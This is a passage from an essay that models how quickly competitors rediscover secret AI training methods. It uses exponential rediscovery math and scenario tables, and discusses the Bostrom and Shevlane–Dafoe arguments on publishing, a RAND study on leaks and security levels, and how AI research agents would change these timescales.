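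We know about all three examples because somebody published. If OpenAI found a method in 2022 that nobody else has found since, no list of independent discoveries includes it. Such lists therefore overstate how quickly others rediscover secret AI methods, as similar lists did for steamboats.

### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that n groups are looking for a method, that they work independently, and that each would need T years on average. Suppose also that a group is as likely to succeed in one week as in any other, however long it has been searching. The chance that one group has found nothing after t years is then e^(−t/T). The chance that none of the n groups has found anything is

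(e^(−t/T))^n = e^(−nt/T).

This is the same curve with T/n in place of T, so the first of n groups succeeds after T/n years on average. If five groups would each need five years on average, the secret lasts an average of one year.

How long a secret lasts can differ widely from the average. In this example, there is a 50% chance that the secret ends within about eight months and a 14% chance that it lasts more than two years.

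The result changes a great deal if the assumptions do:

| Change to the example | First other group finds the method after | Anyone can read about it after |
|---|---|---|
| None: five independent groups, all of which publish | 1 year | 1 year |
| Three of the five stay silent | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| All five stay silent | 1 year | Never, but the last group finds it after 11.4 years |
| All five try the same experiments in the same order | 5 years | 5 years |
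| All five must first wait two years for better chips | 3 years | 3 years |
| A product shows that the method works, so 15 groups search and each needs 2.5 years | 2 months | 2 months |

Shared ideas can speed up or slow down independent rediscovery. AI researchers read the same papers, so a published step towards the method shortens the search for all of them. But they can also make the same mistake, as when several groups tried tree search after o1. They may also all lack something the method needs, such as a strong enough base model.

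When researchers stop communicating, their work diverges. Clancy describes how the topics of scientific papers on the two sides of the First World War grew less similar each year after journals stopped crossing the lines. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialties during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. If AI companies stop reading one another's best work, their methods may diverge in the same way, and each secret would last longer than the coincidences of 2021 and 2022 suggest.

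The last row of the table shows the effect of a public demonstration like the o1 announcement. Its figures are invented, but its two months is not far from the four months DeepSeek took. A company that wants to keep a method secret for long therefore has to hide the result too, which is difficult if it needs revenue from it.

When the groups that find a method don't publish it, followers are affected more than the leader. The leader loses exclusive use of the method after one year whether or not the next group publishes, but a follower outside the five has to wait until a group that publishes finds it. How fast a method reaches everyone therefore depends largely on how fast it is found by companies that still publish, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

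Nobody knows T in advance, either, so the fact that a secret has lasted is some evidence that it will keep lasting. Suppose a method is equally likely to be easy, taking each of the five groups one year on average to find, or hard, taking each of them nine. The secret still lasts one year on average. But if nobody has found the method after a year, it is almost certainly hard, and the leader can expect to keep it secret for nearly two more years.

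### The case for withholding

Even a delay of a few months could matter, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Suppose a developer has built a very capable AI system and needs another six months to design, install and test controls for it. If competitors have the same algorithms, a developer that waits may lose its lead to a less careful one. The more competitors are close behind, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

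If a developer's whole lead depends on one secret method, and such a secret lasts a year on average, the developer has a 61% chance under the model of keeping that lead for six months. If the developer has already shown publicly what the method can do, and the average falls to two months, the chance is 5%.

A leader usually has more than one secret, though, and followers have to find most of them to catch up. Suppose it discovers one useful method a month and each stays secret for only a year. It then holds about twelve secrets at any time. If each method does the work of 5% more chips, twelve together are worth 1.05^12, or about 1.8 times as much compute. Merton thought that if a genius's discoveries had stayed unknown, other scientists would eventually have made them too, but it would have taken many lesser scientists to make them all. Followers would probably rediscover a leading company's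 secrets in the same way, with DeepSeek finding some and Moonshot or a university finding others, so each would get the full set only if the others published.

Followers with little compute also search more slowly. If a group's speed is proportional to the compute it has for experiments, five groups with a tenth as much as in the example would each need 50 years on average, and the first would succeed after about ten. Many methods would take less time because they can be tested with little compute. Even the transformer needed only eight chips. But the benefits of some methods, such as DeepSeek's recipe for R1, appear only in larger models.

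Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that when criminals or hostile states could misuse a publication, it makes the largest difference to those of intermediate skill, in what they call the "Goldilocks zone". People with very little skill can't apply it, and the most skilled would have found it anyway. After OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 model, critics argued that a government running a disinformation campaign could build its own. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that it is a mistake to focus on the most capable attacker, because many others have less talent and fewer chips.

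What a developer releases determines who gains something they couldn't have produced themselves. An original insight helps skilled groups that had nearly found it. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and weights help those who couldn't pay for the training. Large companies that have to defend against misuse, such as Facebook, are also among the most likely to find the insight themselves, so they need the publication less than most attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing does more harm than good for security in a significant share of AI cases.

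They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same work, because if every group reasons that way, every group publishes. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the model, this is the difference between one year and 11.4 years. The advice is hard to follow in a competitive industry, because a company that stays silent can't make the others do the same, and DeepSeek has good commercial reasons to keep publishing.

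### Leaks

Secret methods can also leak before a competitor rediscovers them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study that the American research organization RAND published in July, lists 44 ways a training method could get out. A method can be harder to protect than model weights, which are large files that a company can lock in a few guarded servers, because it may be a few lines of code that dozens of employees know by heart. Experts at RAND's workshop said that an insight as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

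The shelf life of an insight, as RAND calls it, ranges from weeks to years and depends partly on when someone else finds it. It also depends on how much outsiders can observe. They can easily see that a company has built a reasoning model, but a small training trick may leave no trace in the product.

The model can include leaks. If a secret would leak after L years on average, it lasts

1 / (n/T + 1/L)

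years. With five groups and T = 5, a leak every two years on average shortens the secret's life from twelve months to eight. If the groups had so little compute that rediscovery took ten years, the same risk would shorten it from ten years to 20 months. Tight security therefore pays off mainly for methods that others would be slow to find. It adds little for a method that five strong competitors are already close to.

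Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe, though it could sell the recipe to someone who has them. For a well-equipped thief, a method can be worth more than a finished model because it also improves every later model.

RAND describes five levels of protection and illustrates them with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how it affects a colleague's secret recipe. With no protection, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At the second level, his team leader sends her a summary of the part she needs. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two of its developers write a summary in an isolated building, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it to her on a storage device. RAND considers the first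 two levels ordinary good practice but warns that the top two would change how a company works and might require government help.

### What secrecy costs

Such barriers slow the leader's own research and keep out people who might notice a danger. Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about ability, because users soon notice a weak model, while a dangerous one may seem fine until it fails. Outsiders are less attached to the project and could correct this bias. Shevlane and Dafoe add that published research lets people see what AI companies are working on, which they need to hold the companies to account.

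Bostrom therefore wants developers to share safety techniques even if they keep other methods secret, as long as this doesn't reveal too much else. RLHF shows how hard it can be to separate safety techniques from other methods. Safety researchers developed it, and by Bostrom's rule they should have published it. Yet RAND uses RLHF as its example of a valuable secret, because anyone who had obtained it early could have made every later model more useful. A company that withheld all such methods would also withhold much of its safety research.

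A developer could partly avoid the problem by publishing now and stopping later, much as Sutskever proposed to OpenAI's founders in 2016. Bostrom thinks early openness does little harm, because anything published long before AI becomes dangerous will have spread by then anyway. But people who favor openness so that everyone shares in the benefits can't rely on a promise the developer plans to withdraw. The developer would also have to recognize when to stop.

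### If AI systems do the research

AI agents that run experiments would speed up rediscovery, but they would also speed up the leader's discoveries. The earlier example, with one new secret a month and a 5% gain from each, shows how much depends on who has the better agents:

| Speed of research | New secrets per month | How long each lasts | Secrets held | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 1.8 times |
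| Everyone five times as fast | 5 | 2.4 months | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Leader five times as fast, others twice | 5 | 6 months | 30 | 4.3 times |
| Only the leader five times as fast | 5 | 12 months | 60 | 19 times |

The last column is too high if the methods overlap, as many improvements to the transformer do. Overlap wouldn't change the order of the rows.

The leader has some reason to expect one of the lower rows, because it can use its best agents for months before selling them and has more chips to run them on. Agents already do much of the engineering needed to replicate a paper, but a follower with a tenth of the compute can run only a tenth as many experiments of a given size.

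Once a company sells its agents, however, followers can give them the same problems. If an agent found a method cheaply, another copy may well find it again, so the method would stay secret only until a follower posed the problem. Methods that came from very large experiments would be safer, because a follower might be unable to pay for the right experiment even if its agents suggested it.

Even if everyone speeds up equally and the leader holds as many secrets as before, each secret lasts only 2.4 months. If a developer wanted to use its lead for safety work and Bostrom's six months of testing still took six months, its chance of finishing before others found a given method would fall from 61% to 8%. The chance would stay at 61% only if agents also made the testing five times as fast.
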